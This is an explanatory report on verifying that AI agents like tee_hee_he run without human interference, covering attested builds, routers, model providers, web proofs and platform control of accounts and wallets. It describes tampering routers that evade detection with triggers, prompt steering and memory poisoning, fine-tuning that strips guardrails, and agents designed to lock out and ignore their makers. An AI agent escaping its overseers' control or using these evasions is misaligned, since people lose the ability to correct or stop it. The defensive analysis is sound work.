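In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tested how often reproducible builds work in practice. They collected 115 enclave projects from a GitHub list and two cloud marketplaces. For 88 of these, the developers hadn't published both the source code and either a reference measurement or the finished program to compare a build against. The team reproduced seven of the other 27 from public documentation and three more with the developers' help. They couldn't reproduce the remaining 91% of the 115 projects.

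Most of these projects were SGX software, and over a quarter were academic prototypes, so the figure isn't an estimate for AI agents. Only three projects in the sample used TDX, and none were reproducible. For one of them, only two of the five registers matched, and the researchers never learned why the other three didn't.

The causes they did find were mostly mundane:

| Project | Why the measurements differed | Did they match in the end? |
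|---|---|---|
| CCF (SGX version) | The program depended on the folder path used for the build | Yes, once the developers revealed the path |
| Gramine | The developers had used a different version of Linux from the documented one | Yes, once the developers described their setup |
| MongoDB-SGX | Every build generates a new security certificate | No |
| Secret Network (SGX version) | The developers sign the program with a key they don't disclose | No |
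| Ternoa | The developers don't know all the dependencies themselves | No |

Seventeen projects could not be reproduced. For 11 of them, the developers didn't reply and the cause remained unknown. The 11 included Phala's older SGX software and Sapphire, a product of the blockchain company Oasis. Oasis' own *A Cup of TEE, Please* calls it critical that outsiders can rebuild every component. A hash doesn't show what changed, so an outsider can't tell whether a mismatch comes from a stray date in the build or a back door.

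Developers can make their builds reproducible if they plan for it. Among the non-academic projects, Wilde and colleagues could reproduce three of the seven that used tools designed to pin dependencies, but only about one in twenty of those with no identifiable build system. One developer told them that fixing an existing project had taken an employee five or six weeks. Dstack's machine image uses one of these tools, Yocto, and Phala's *dstack completes security audit a milestone for confidential cloud* now describes the image as reproducible. A reproducible machine image doesn't make the container image reproducible, because each agent's developers build their own container image.

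### Building inside an attested machine

Developers can avoid the problem by having an enclave do the build. Hugenroth and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as "attestable builds", and *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) sets out the steps. The developer gives the source code to a builder program in an enclave. The builder hashes the source code and the build settings, compiles the program, and computes the measurement that the finished program will have. It puts a hash of these three values in the report data of its own quote. Anyone can then check that source code with a given hash produced a program with a given measurement, and compare that measurement with the one in the agent's quote. Nobody has to repeat the build, so it doesn't matter if it contains stray dates.

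The checker now has to trust the builder, so the builder's software must also be open to inspection. *Kettle* (2026) describes a builder whose machine image anyone can rebuild from published source. This one reproducible image can serve many projects whose own builds aren't reproducible. Kettle's measurement also includes the kernel's starting parameters, because otherwise the host could change them between builds unnoticed.

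A compiler that secretly inserts a back door would defeat the scheme even in a genuine enclave, unless somebody found it by inspecting the builder. The certificate also loses its value if the chip maker revokes its approval of the builder's hardware or firmware. The developer must then rebuild the program and, if its measurement has changed, redeploy the agent.

*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores another option, running the compiler in a system that produces a mathematical proof that it ran correctly. This approach doesn't depend on trusted hardware, but Imamura considers such proofs impractical for heavy builds because they take more work to produce as the computation grows.

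### Agents with secret code

All of this assumes that the source code is public. Some developers have a reason to keep it secret, such as preventing rivals from copying an agent's trading strategy. Allen and colleagues point out that attestation proves no property of code that is kept secret. Outsiders know that a particular program ran without interference, but not whether it gives its developers a way in.

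A zero-knowledge proof could show that the code has a certain property without revealing the code, but Allen and colleagues see two problems. The proof would be about a file, and wouldn't show that the agent the user is dealing with is running that file. And a property such as "contains no back door" is too open-ended to express easily in mathematics.

When an agent's code is secret, one proposal is to have a language model read it inside an enclave. The model writes an assessment of the code's vulnerabilities and back doors, and the enclave signs the assessment together with the code's hash. The code stays private, and users can check for the same hash in the agent's own attestation quote. If the program needs compiling, the hash of the source code won't match the measurement of the compiled program, so Imamura adds an attested build to link the two.

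The prototypes are modest. *πCreds* (2026) reports that the model audited a toy web server and found a password-like key written into the code and a flaw that exposed the database. Imamura's prototype has no language model and runs a standard security scanner on a Python script.

A developer who is trying to fool the auditor is much harder to catch. Allen and colleagues leave open how reliable the audits would be against code designed to pass them. *πCreds* acknowledges that attacks on the model could make it miss flaws or leak the secret code. An earlier proposal, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), promises only a "soft guarantee". The auditor has to be public for users to trust it, so a dishonest developer could run a copy privately and rewrite the back door until the code passed. Imamura also warns that developers could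 commission many audits and publish only the favourable ones. Users can insist on a particular audit in advance, but the developer could still test the code privately first.

A stronger model would help. Allen and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos model has found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities on its own, so an audit by a similarly capable model could catch many flaws. But developers can't load a company's closed model into their own enclave. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) offers a choice between running small open models inside the enclave and sending requests to outside models such as GPT or Gemini. The outside models reason better, but the companies that run them receive any code the requests contain.

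For most agents, publishing the code is better. A developer who needs to protect a trading strategy could still publish the part that handles passwords, keys and updates, since a human would most likely get in through that part. But users would need assurance that the secret part can't reach those passwords and keys.

### Who runs these checks?

Nobody seems to have counted how many people verify AI agents' attestation quotes, but indirect evidence suggests very few do. Wilde and colleagues interviewed 12 developers of enclave software, only one of whom treated reproducibility as a priority. That developer's customers thought verification was important until they learned what it involved, and were then content with a checkbox. Another developer expected most people to prefer trusting a service or a published value. The sample is small, and these developers build SGX software rather than agents,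 but their customers have more at stake than people who follow an agent's joke account, and so more reason to verify.

By 7 November 2024, 92 people had starred tee_hee_he's GitHub repository. The unofficial $TEE token had been worth tens of millions of dollars the week before. A star is only a bookmark, so it doesn't show that any of those 92 people rebuilt the image or decoded the quote.

Not everyone needs to run the check. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a few skilled users could read the code, rebuild it and publish the expected measurement for everyone else. A Phala developer described a similar role for a security auditor in *Dstack*, the forum thread in which the framework began. Other followers would again be relying on a person's word, but anyone with the skill could repeat the work and expose a false result. Someone would need to repeat it for every new version of the agent,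 because changing a single line of code changes the hash.

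## Who is in control when the language model runs on someone else's server?

The tee_hee_he enclave protected the agent's control loop, memory and passwords, but the language model that wrote its posts ran on other companies' servers. Whoever controlled the model's replies could decide what the agent posted without knowing its passwords.

The same gap matters more when the agent has money. Suppose an agent asks a model which token to buy, and its code buys whichever one the reply names. The enclave keeps the wallet key secret, but someone who can write the reply can still spend the money, because the program will sign the transaction for them. The attestation quote stays valid because the program is still doing what its published code describes.

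Developers can limit the damage by writing rules into the code, such as a maximum payment or a fixed list of tokens. The company that runs the model can't remove those rules, but whoever answers the model call makes the decisions within them.

### One call, step by step

Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that offers many companies' models at one address and sends one bill. OpenRouter, which tee_hee_he used, is an example. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe what happens to a request on the way:

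1. The control loop assembles a prompt from the agent's instructions, its memory and whatever it has just read. It encrypts the prompt and sends it to the router with an API key.
2. The router decrypts the prompt, checks the key and chooses a provider, meaning a company that runs the model. It encrypts the prompt again and sends it on, using the router's own account with that provider.
3. The provider decrypts the prompt, runs the model and returns the answer.
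4. The router decrypts the answer, records the usage for billing, and encrypts the answer again for the agent.
5. The control loop reads the answer and acts on it.

The encryption is TLS, which also protects ordinary websites. It keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but one encrypted connection runs from the agent to the router and a separate one runs from the router to the provider. The router can therefore read every prompt and answer in plain text, and it could replace the provider's answer without the agent being able to tell.

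Even an honest router makes choices for the agent. By default, OpenRouter prefers providers that haven't had a significant outage in the last 30 seconds. It then picks at random among the cheaper ones, weighted by the inverse square of the price, so a provider charging $1 is four times as likely to get the request as one charging $2. If a provider fails before it has produced any text, OpenRouter can silently try another. According to OpenRouter's guide, a developer who wants a particular provider must name it and turn these fallbacks off. The router's "auto" setting can also change the model from prompt to prompt. Followers who read the agent's code may therefore learn the name of the model but not which company ran it.

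A dishonest router could also rewrite the prompt or the answer. Or it could discard an answer, return an error, and wait for the program to try again, repeating this until the model produced something the router's staff liked. The staff would then be choosing the agent's posts, as Andy Ayrey did for Truth Terminal. The tee_hee_he quote can't rule out that someone at OpenRouter did this.

Some routers tamper with answers. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers bought from online shops and 400 free ones collected from public communities, and found nine that inserted malicious code. One router took cryptocurrency from a wallet after the researchers exposed the wallet's private key. Given where the routers came from, these results provide little evidence about large commercial services, but they show why an agent's code should never put a wallet key in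 a prompt.

The provider has similar powers. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that when Anthropic's filters detect likely spam or malware, the company can automatically add instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. It can also stop the model from responding in a narrow set of cases and close the account in severe ones. These measures are meant to prevent misuse, not to take over agents. But an automated account that posts day and night might well set off a spam filter, and Anthropic's added instructions could then influence what it posts.

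A provider can also run a different model from the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives two ordinary motives: a smaller or compressed model costs less to run, and a provider under heavy load may send requests to whichever version is available.

| Party | How it could steer the agent | How it could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the API key | Possibly by filtering prompts | Cancel the key or stop paying |
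| Router | Change the model, the prompt or the answer | Refuse requests or close the account |
| Model provider | Change the model, add instructions or alter the answer | Refuse requests, close the account or retire the model |

### When the operator answers the calls

The operator could also type the replies, using a server that accepts requests in the same format as a commercial model service. Setting up a router is easy too. Xie and colleagues mention an open-source template with tens of thousands of installations.

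If the agent's code reads the model's address from a setting that the attestation quote doesn't cover, the operator can enter the address of their own server and have a human write the posts. The quote will still be genuine and the passwords will still be secret. In the version of dstack that zkSecurity audited, the machine's owner could have done the same.

Anyone checking the agent should look for the model's address in the measured code and find out whether the company at that address is independent of the operator. The code must also verify the server's TLS certificate, because otherwise whoever controls the network could redirect the call.

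### Who owns the API key?

Each call to the model carries an API key that belongs to somebody's account. According to OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging*, calls fail if the key has been disabled or the account has run out of credit. The account's owner can cause either failure from a web browser, without access to the enclave, and followers will only see the agent stop posting.

The owner may also be able to stop the agent from discussing particular subjects. OpenRouter can block a prompt before it reaches a provider, and its documentation gives an example of a filter that applies to a single API key. If account owners can set such filters freely, an owner could block every prompt that mentions a rival's token.

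Developers could give the agent several keys from different people, so that no single key owner could stop it. But if the keys lead to different models, someone who cancels one key forces the agent onto another model and so gains some influence over its decisions. The program could also open its own account from inside the enclave, much as tee_hee_he took over its mailbox. No outsider would then have the account's password, but the router or provider could still close the account, and the agent would have to pay its own bills.

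### Can outsiders notice a swapped model?

Researchers can often identify a model by its "fingerprint", the statistical patterns in its answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this method on unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper open model. Guan (2026), summarising the audit in *AEX*, reports that about 46% of the endpoints tested (the addresses at which services offer models) failed the fingerprint check.

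Substitution is harder to spot if the provider swaps only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this, based on 143,955 responses, many of them from honest endpoints that offered two open models through OpenRouter. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged an honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time.

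That is enough to catch a provider that routinely saves money this way, but not someone who replaces a single answer just before a large trade, because no single response reveals a substitution. A dishonest router could also misbehave only when serving the agent and not the testers, since it can tell them apart by their API keys. Liu and colleagues found two routers that used triggers to evade detection.

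Guan proposes that providers sign each answer together with the request, so that a router that changed either one would leave a mismatch. Routers often have legitimate reasons to edit prompts, such as adding default settings, so the scheme lets a trusted router sign a record of its changes. Guan acknowledges that a signature doesn't show which model ran, or that the provider added no hidden instructions. The scheme also needs providers to cooperate, and so far it is a prototype.

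### Web proofs and enclave proxies

Two other methods can show which server an answer came from, and neither needs the provider's help.

A web proof is a notarised record of a visit to a website or online service. Ordinary TLS doesn't produce such a record, because the visitor and the server share the same secret session key, and the visitor could use it to make up a conversation afterwards. In a web proof, the visitor and a second party, the notary, each have only part of the visitor's key during the session, so they must encrypt the messages together. The notary never sees the text. At the end, the notary signs a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the conversation. The visitor can then publish some parts of the conversation and keep others, such as the API key, hidden. Anyone can check the published parts against the notary's signature.

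An enclave proxy is simpler. A small program in an enclave forwards the agent's request to the provider and signs a record of the exchange. This is faster, but the proxy handles everything in plain text, so anyone who breaks the enclave's protection can read the agent's prompts and API keys as well as forge records.

An agent that already runs in an enclave needs either method less. If its measured code connects directly to the provider and checks the certificate, the agent's own quote is evidence of which server it consults. A web proof would mainly add protection in case the enclave's hardware failed. Agents that run on ordinary machines can use the two methods to prove where the answers came from without moving the whole agent into an enclave.

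### How much do the proofs slow an agent down?

Grigor and colleagues at Oxford measured this in December 2025 as part of VET, their framework for checking an agent's outputs. In VET, a public document lists the agent's model, its data sources, the rules for building each request, and the kind of proof that must accompany each answer. The document's hash is the agent's identity.

They sent fixed-size messages (a request of 500 bytes and a reply of one kilobyte) to five models from a machine on Google Cloud. They compared direct calls with calls through an enclave proxy and calls with a web proof. Conversations with web proofs ran for up to 32 messages. The average times, in seconds, were:

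| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The proxy added at most about 20% to the time a call took. Web proofs added roughly 15% to 80% for the first message, and by the 32nd message a call took two to eight times as long as a direct one. The size of the model made little difference. The delay grows because the agent resends the whole conversation with every message, and the joint encryption takes longer for longer texts. An agent that regularly summarises its older messages would avoid much of this delay.

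Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically less than threefold. That is true early in a conversation, but by the 32nd message the slowdown was more than threefold for four of the five models. The ratios for the 32nd message are probably somewhat too high, because the direct times come from a single short message, and a direct call with 31 earlier messages attached would also be slower.

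With one long connection, the notary's capacity ran out after about six messages. To allow longer conversations, the team opened a new connection for each message and prepared the next connection while the model was still answering. They also tried running the notary in a TDX enclave, which made a 32-message session about 12% slower.

To test the idea on a realistic task, they built a trading agent called VeriTrade. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and betting odds from Polymarket, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose trades, and makes them on the exchange CoW Swap. VeriTrade uses an enclave proxy to fetch the prices and odds because they are public. For the model call, the team tested a web proof and a proxy 20 times each. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with the web proof and 4.2 seconds with the proxy. They chose the web proof because the model call contains an API key and may contain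 a private prompt.

A delay of a second or two hardly matters to an agent that trades occasionally or, like tee_hee_he, posts every half hour, but it would matter to one that holds live conversations or competes with fast traders.

### What a proof of origin leaves open

A valid VeriTrade proof shows that Anthropic's server gave a particular answer to a particular request, and that the request followed the published rules, so the machine's owner can't pass off an invented answer as Claude's. With such proofs, Ayrey could have settled some of the suspicions about Truth Terminal by showing that a model wrote each post, but he couldn't have shown that he published every answer it gave.

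As Grigor and colleagues state, the proof assumes that the provider is honest. If Anthropic ran another model or added instructions, the proof would look the same. The proof also assumes that the notary is honest. A notary that colluded with the agent's operator could sign a conversation that never took place, and so could anyone who stole the notary's signing key. The current version has no protection against replay, so an operator could present an old answer as a new one.

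A web proof also covers only the response from the first server the agent contacts. In the Oxford tests, the GPT-4o calls went to RedPill, a router, and not directly to OpenAI. A proof of such a call shows what RedPill's server returned, but anyone checking the proof has to trust RedPill that the text came from GPT-4o. The same would apply to an agent that used OpenRouter.

Xie and colleagues propose to close this gap with AEGIS, a design that moves the sensitive part of the router into an enclave. The router's operator still handles accounts and billing, but only the enclave can read the prompts and answers. The agent checks the enclave's measurement before it sends anything. The enclave passes the text on unchanged, and only to addresses fixed in its measured code. The trusted part is 851 lines of code, short enough for a person to read, and it adds about six milliseconds to a short request.

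With AEGIS, the router's staff can no longer read a prompt or rewrite an answer. They can still refuse a request and choose which of their accounts with the provider to use. Like VET, the design assumes that the provider is honest. An agent can get much the same protection by connecting to a provider directly, but it then loses the router's ability to switch providers when one has an outage or closes the account.

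### Running the model in an enclave

Developers can remove the outside provider by running the model in an enclave too. They need an open-weight model, such as Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen, which Hu and colleagues name. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPU needs its own protected mode, which Nvidia's recent chips offer. If the measurement covers a hash of the weights, anyone can confirm that the agent uses a particular model.

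This is a much stronger result than a web proof because it shows which model produced the answer. A web proof shows only which company's server sent it. Grigor and colleagues estimate that the method makes the model at most about 30% slower. A purely mathematical proof of the same fact wouldn't depend on trusted hardware, but it is still far too slow. They cite a proof that takes about 15 seconds per output for a network with 61,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model.

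| Method | What it shows | Whom followers still have to trust | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave proxy | Which server gave the answer | The server's owner and the chip maker | 1–20% |
| Web proof | Which server gave the answer | The server's owner and the notary | 15–80% at first, then two to eight times |
| Model in an enclave | Which model gave the answer | The chip makers | Up to about 30% |
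| Mathematical proof | Which model gave the answer | Nobody, if the mathematics is sound | 100 to 10,000 times |

Followers who verify the model still don't know what its training has made it likely to do. Hu and colleagues point to research in which a few hours of further training removed an open model's safety guardrails. An operator could use similar training before launch to make a model favour a certain token. The hash would then match the altered weights, so a checker should compare it with the hash of the developer's released version.

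An agent that runs its own model doesn't need an API key for it, and nobody can retire the weights it already has. But somebody has to pay for a machine with a suitable GPU, which costs far more than a few calls a day to a router. Developers can instead use a service that runs open models in enclaves. Xie and colleagues mention Tinfoil and Privatemode, whose customers can check the software before they send a prompt. Such a service can't secretly change the model, but it can still close the customer's account.

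Only the companies that make closed models such as Claude and GPT could run them in enclaves and publish the measurements. If they did, followers would know that the same model had answered every time, even if they couldn't inspect it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes enclaves as a promising remedy for swapped models, but one that depends on providers adopting them.

### What deployed agents use

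Nobody seems to have counted how many deployed agents run their models in enclaves. Grigor and colleagues observe that many agents rely on outside companies for the model and run only light control code themselves, citing Truth Terminal, ai16z and the contestants in Alpha Arena, a trading competition between AI agents. These are a few prominent cases, and only some of them claim to be free of human control, but tee_hee_he, which made that claim as strongly as any agent, also used an outside model.

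Labels such as "confidential AI" can be misleading. Xie and colleagues describe a gateway from the company OpenGradient that runs in an enclave and signs a hash of each answer, but forwards the prompts to outside providers. If an agent uses this gateway, attestation covers the router but not the model. The agent's followers would need more than the word "enclave" to know which parts of the system it covers.

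### Prices, search results and messages

A model in an enclave still bases its decisions on the input the program gives it. A trading agent reads prices, a research agent reads search results, and an agent on X reads whatever people write to it. Anyone who can alter this input can influence the agent without changing the model.

Web proofs and enclave proxies help with part of the problem. They can show that a price really came from CoinGecko, so the owner of the machine can't feed the agent a false one. In cryptocurrency, a system that fetches outside data in this way is called an oracle. Allen and colleagues stress that an oracle guarantees the source of the data, not its accuracy. If CoinGecko published a wrong price, VeriTrade would make a bad decision and still produce a valid proof of it.

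Accurate data can also result from manipulation. VeriTrade treats the odds on Polymarket as a measure of market sentiment. In a betting market with little money in it, one person could shift the odds with a modest bet. The agent would read the new odds correctly and might trade on them, and every proof would be valid.

Messages are the easiest way to steer an agent, because anyone can send one. Hu and colleagues cite findings that language models are unusually sensitive to small nudges, and that attackers can plant text in an agent's memory, where it may influence later decisions. A public agent is meant to respond to people, so its developers can't block all such influence.

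The operator knows the full prompt and can run a private copy of the agent with the same model, which gives them an advantage over other people who write to the agent. They can test messages on the copy until one reliably produces the post or trade they want, then send that message to the real agent from an anonymous account. If the code and prompt are public, anyone can do the same, which at least removes the operator's advantage. An operator who also runs a website that the agent reads can put the message there and doesn't need an anonymous account, so a checker should find out who controls each address that the program contacts.

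## What power do platforms keep over the agent's accounts?

X checks every login against its own database, so an agent can lose its account even if only the agent knows the password. X can reset the password, lock or suspend the account, and delete its posts or hide them from search. It can also give the account to someone who shows they used to own it. None of this changes anything inside the enclave, so if X had given tee_hee_he's account back to its makers on the third day, the attestation quote would still have been valid afterward.

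### Support desks and email administrators

To X, tee_hee_he's handover could have looked like a theft, because the password and email address changed and every session ended. X's *Authenticity* (2025), a policy on fake and misused accounts, warns users that unexpected changes may mean someone has broken into their account, and offers a way to report it. One of the makers could have reported a theft, and X's records would have matched the report. There is no sign that any of them tried, and X might have refused. But outsiders can't check a promise never to ask X for help, just as they can't check a promise to forget a password.

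Administrators at the email provider, Cock.li, could also take over the account by requesting a password reset from X, reading the message on their own server and choosing a new password. The claim that no human could take over tee_hee_he therefore depended on the staff of both Cock.li and X.

An agent could avoid this by running its own mail server in the enclave, but the server would need a domain name. The registrar that manages the name could redirect the mail, including any reset message, to another server. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), a case study of the Spore.fun agents, lists registrars among the gatekeepers that an enclave can't exclude.

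### Phone verification

If X detects suspicious activity, it can lock an account until the user solves a puzzle or supplies more information, such as a phone number. A program might solve the puzzle, but it would have to borrow a phone number from someone, and whoever receives that number's text messages might then be able to reset the password. tee_hee_he's makers had removed phone numbers to prevent this. The program could delete the number once X unlocked the account, but the lender might already have reset the password.

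### OAuth tokens, API access and price

tee_hee_he posted with an OAuth token, which works only while X accepts it. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow the company to limit, suspend or end a developer's access to its API, the interface through which programs read and post. The agent would still have its password and could go back to posting through a browser. But the same rules forbid scripting the website and warn that it may lead to permanent suspension.

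This is also a problem for the handover, because tee_hee_he's program used a scripted browser to change the account's password and lock out its makers. An agent that did this today would give X grounds to suspend the account before it had posted anything.

Sun and colleagues suggested using encumbrance to stop the owner of the app's developer account from interfering. If an enclave held that account, the agent's makers could no longer cut it off, but X still could.

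Someone also has to pay for the agent's access to X's API. X's guidelines limit free access to non-commercial use, which would be hard to claim for an agent that sells a token. X sells access through prepaid credits, which the buyer can't transfer, and it can change the price at any time. An agent that can't pay loses its approved way of posting.

### X's rules for bots

Hu and Rong recorded X's rules as of the first half of 2025. X's developer guide and current automation rules are both more recent.

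| Subject | Recorded by Hu and Rong in 2025 | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 2,400 a day, with further half-hourly caps | API limits vary by function and price tier |
| Content | No duplicate posts or manipulation of trending topics | The same |
| Phone number | Developer accounts must keep a verified one on record | Not on the guide's list of requirements for bots, but X may ask for one when it locks an account |
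| Identity | The April 2025 policy forbids "inauthentic" accounts and behaviour | That policy still applies; a bot must also carry an "Automated" label, name its operator and link to an account that a human manages |
| AI-written replies | Not discussed | X must approve the bot in writing first |

The daily limit hardly matters for these agents, since tee_hee_he made 48 posts a day and the original Spore.fun agent averaged about 140 between January and April 2025. The rules on replies are a bigger obstacle, because about 95% of the Spore.fun agent's 17,214 posts were replies. In February 2026, X began blocking automated replies through the API unless the original poster had mentioned or quoted the bot, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Many of the Spore.fun agent's replies may have met that condition, but it would now also need X's approval to send them.

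People who type their replies by hand face no such restriction. A person pretending to be an AI can therefore reply to anyone on X without the invitation that a genuine agent needs.

The identity rules fit badly with an agent that is supposed to have no operator. Its makers could comply by naming themselves and linking one of their own accounts. X describes the link as a means of contact and accountability, so linking needn't let anyone post as the agent. But X also holds users ultimately responsible for what their accounts do, so makers who had locked themselves out of the agent's account would be responsible for posts they couldn't delete.

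X also requires an app that acts through someone's account to stop as soon as that person asks. If X regards the makers as the account's users, an agent built to ignore them breaks this rule.

### Can an agent own an account?

X recognises no claim by tee_hee_he to its account, although Nous Research says that the agent has "exclusive ownership" of it. X's policy forbids trading, buying and selling accounts, including temporary or permanent transfers. The agent's makers sold nothing, and a program isn't a legal person, so X could say that no transfer took place and that the account still belongs to the makers. They would then have a good case for getting it back. If X decided that they had transferred the account, it could suspend the account.

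In November 2024, X's lawyers objected in a Texas court to any transfer of the X accounts of Infowars, the bankrupt media business of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. They argued that accounts can't be sold and ultimately belong to X (CNN, 2024). Toby Butterfield, who teaches social media law at Columbia, told CNN he had never seen a platform argue this in a dispute over who owns an account. The law professor Eric Goldman said in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Flexes Muscle to Stop Infowars’ X Account Sale to The Onion* that the position wasn't new, but that platforms usually enforce such restrictions quietly.

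Instagram and TikTok have similar terms, though the National Law Review notes that accounts often change hands anyway as part of a business sale.

A similar dispute could arise over an agent. If its makers went bankrupt, their creditors might want to sell the agent's account if it had a large following. Because the password is kept in the enclave, the makers could truthfully tell the judge that they don't have it. But X doesn't need the password, so a court could order X to hand over or close the account.

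X can also suspend an account without a court order or a broken rule. Its terms, in the version preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, let it do so "at any time" if it reasonably believes that the user creates risk or possible legal exposure for the company. An agent whose posts move the price of a memecoin could plausibly fall under that clause.

### Suspensions of AI agents and their makers

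In June 2025, X suspended at least 21 cryptocurrency accounts without notice, including that of the memecoin marketplace Pump.fun. The Defiant's *X Suspends Dozens of Memecoin Accounts, Including Pumpfun’s* lists the agent toolkit ElizaOS among the apparent targets and reports no clear reason for the suspensions. X also suspended the account of Shaw Walters, who created the fund ai16z and later founded Eliza Labs, the company behind ElizaOS.

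Eliza Labs and Walters sued X on 27 August 2025. They alleged that X had demanded $50,000 a month for an enterprise licence and suspended both accounts after they declined to pay (The Block, *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions*, 2025). They also claimed that X had pressed Walters for technical details by promising reinstatement, then launched its own AI agents (Agraz, *Eliza Labs Sues X Corp, Alleging Fraud and Antitrust Violations*, 2025). They asked the court to order X to restore the accounts.

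No court ruled on these allegations. In October the California court sent the case to Texas, because Eliza Labs had agreed to a clause that set where disputes would be heard (Law360's *Eliza Labs, Inc. et al v. X Corporation* (2025)). On 23 December MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* (2025) reported that both sides had agreed to drop all claims. By 29 December the Texas court had dismissed the antitrust claims with prejudice, so Eliza Labs can't bring them again.

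X had restored both accounts by 31 December, after about six months, according to MEXC's *ElizaOS token skyrockets by 150% after its X account was restored* (2025). The timing suggests a settlement, but neither side had announced one. Walters wrote on his return that the company had "almost died" without X.

X treated Bankr, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency on users' instructions, more leniently. It suspended the account on 9 October 2025 and restored it within hours, after users campaigned under the slogan #FreeBankr. X gave no reason for either decision, according to The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash* (2025). Telegram had also suspended Bankr, and the agent was still unavailable there the next day. Meanwhile, its founder directed users to Bankr's own terminal and other networks, including Farcaster.

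None of these reports involves an agent that had locked out its makers. Such an agent's account would probably be harder to restore. Eliza Labs had lawyers, and Bankr had a founder who could speak for it. A program can't sue, and if its makers sued for it, they would have to explain what right they still had to an account they claimed to have given away.

X also forbids suspended users from opening new accounts, and it reserves the right to suspend any other account it believes the same person or entity runs. The makers could therefore lose their personal accounts because of something the agent did.

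X can also act less visibly, by leaving an account's posts out of search results and timelines or by moving its replies down the page. The agent would keep posting, but fewer people would see its posts. A platform that did this to only some posts would be choosing what the public sees of the agent.

### Freezing an agent's money

Whether a company can interfere with an agent's wallet depends on what the wallet holds. As Allen and colleagues note, cryptocurrency lets people open accounts and transfer funds without registering or identifying themselves. But many agents will want cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, because their bills are in dollars and other cryptocurrencies change in price from day to day.

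A stablecoin is a token issued by a company that promises to redeem it for a dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. On Ethereum, each is a contract, a program on the blockchain that records how many tokens each owner has. To pay someone, the agent signs an instruction to this contract. The network's machines check the signature, and the contract then checks whether the sender is on the issuer's blacklist. If the issuer has blacklisted the agent's address, the payment fails even though the signature is valid.

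Tether can also destroy a frozen balance and issue the same amount to somebody else. The enclave would still have the only copy of the key, but the agent would have lost the money.

Ether, Ethereum's native coin, has no issuer that could blacklist an address. The network itself records the balances. tee_hee_he's wallet dealt only in Ether, so no issuer could have frozen it. The operators of individual machines on the network can leave a payment out of the blocks they assemble, but another operator can include it later.

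An agent that holds Ether to avoid a freeze risks losing money if Ether's price falls. If it sells the Ether through an account at an ordinary exchange, it again depends on a company that can suspend the account. Some other tokens can be frozen and some can't, so a checker should read the token's contract to see whether anyone can freeze balances or change the contract to allow freezing later.

A freeze is easy to notice because the blacklisting appears on the public ledger, but followers may never learn that X has hidden an agent's posts.

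### Signing every message

Nous Research's simplest answer, which it chose not to use for tee_hee_he, is for the agent to sign every post with its wallet key and for followers to disregard any post without a valid signature.

This would expose an impostor who got into the account through X's support desk, Cock.li's servers or a borrowed phone number. If X suspended the account, the agent could also continue on Farcaster, where followers could recognise it by its key.

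Signatures can't prevent deletions, but the program could number each message before signing it, so that a gap in the numbers would show that a message was missing. It should also sign the date, because otherwise someone could repost an old message as new.

Fitting an Ethereum signature into a post is also difficult because it takes up 130 characters in its usual written form, almost half of the standard 280. The program could publish the signatures elsewhere, but few followers would look them up unless X or their own software did it for them.

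### Putting the platform's login system in an enclave

Nous Research also proposes that platforms such as X, TikTok and the payment company Stripe run part of their login and permission systems in enclaves that outsiders can check. It says many large technology companies already use such enclaves for privacy and compliance.

If X published the code that changes passwords and issues tokens, along with an attestation quote for the enclave that runs it, an agent could examine the platform the way followers examine the agent. The agent's makers could read the code to see whether support staff can override a password. If the code let a user permanently give up account recovery, X could certify that a particular account could now be controlled only with the agent's key. The agent then wouldn't need a scripted browser, a special mailbox or a search for forgotten sessions.

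This would protect the login but not the account as a whole. X could still suspend the agent or hide its posts, unless the systems that do so also ran in enclaves and their code prevented this. X could also release a new version of the login code that restored the override, so the agent would have to keep checking the code.

X would have little to gain from giving up control of accounts. Ordinary users want support staff who can restore their access when they forget a password, and X wants to be able to remove spam and comply with court orders. Its lawyers have also told a court that X owns the accounts.

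## What can the owner of the machine still do?

The machine's owner, or host, can't read a working enclave or change the program inside it, but can cut the power. The host can also stop the program's messages from arriving, because everything that enters or leaves the enclave passes through equipment the host controls.

Security researchers usually assume that the host is malicious. In *The Forking Way*, Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024) analysed 29 designs that combine enclaves with blockchains, assuming that the host controls memory, storage and network connections. Such a host can drop messages, give the program old data from the disk, and start any number of copies of the program.

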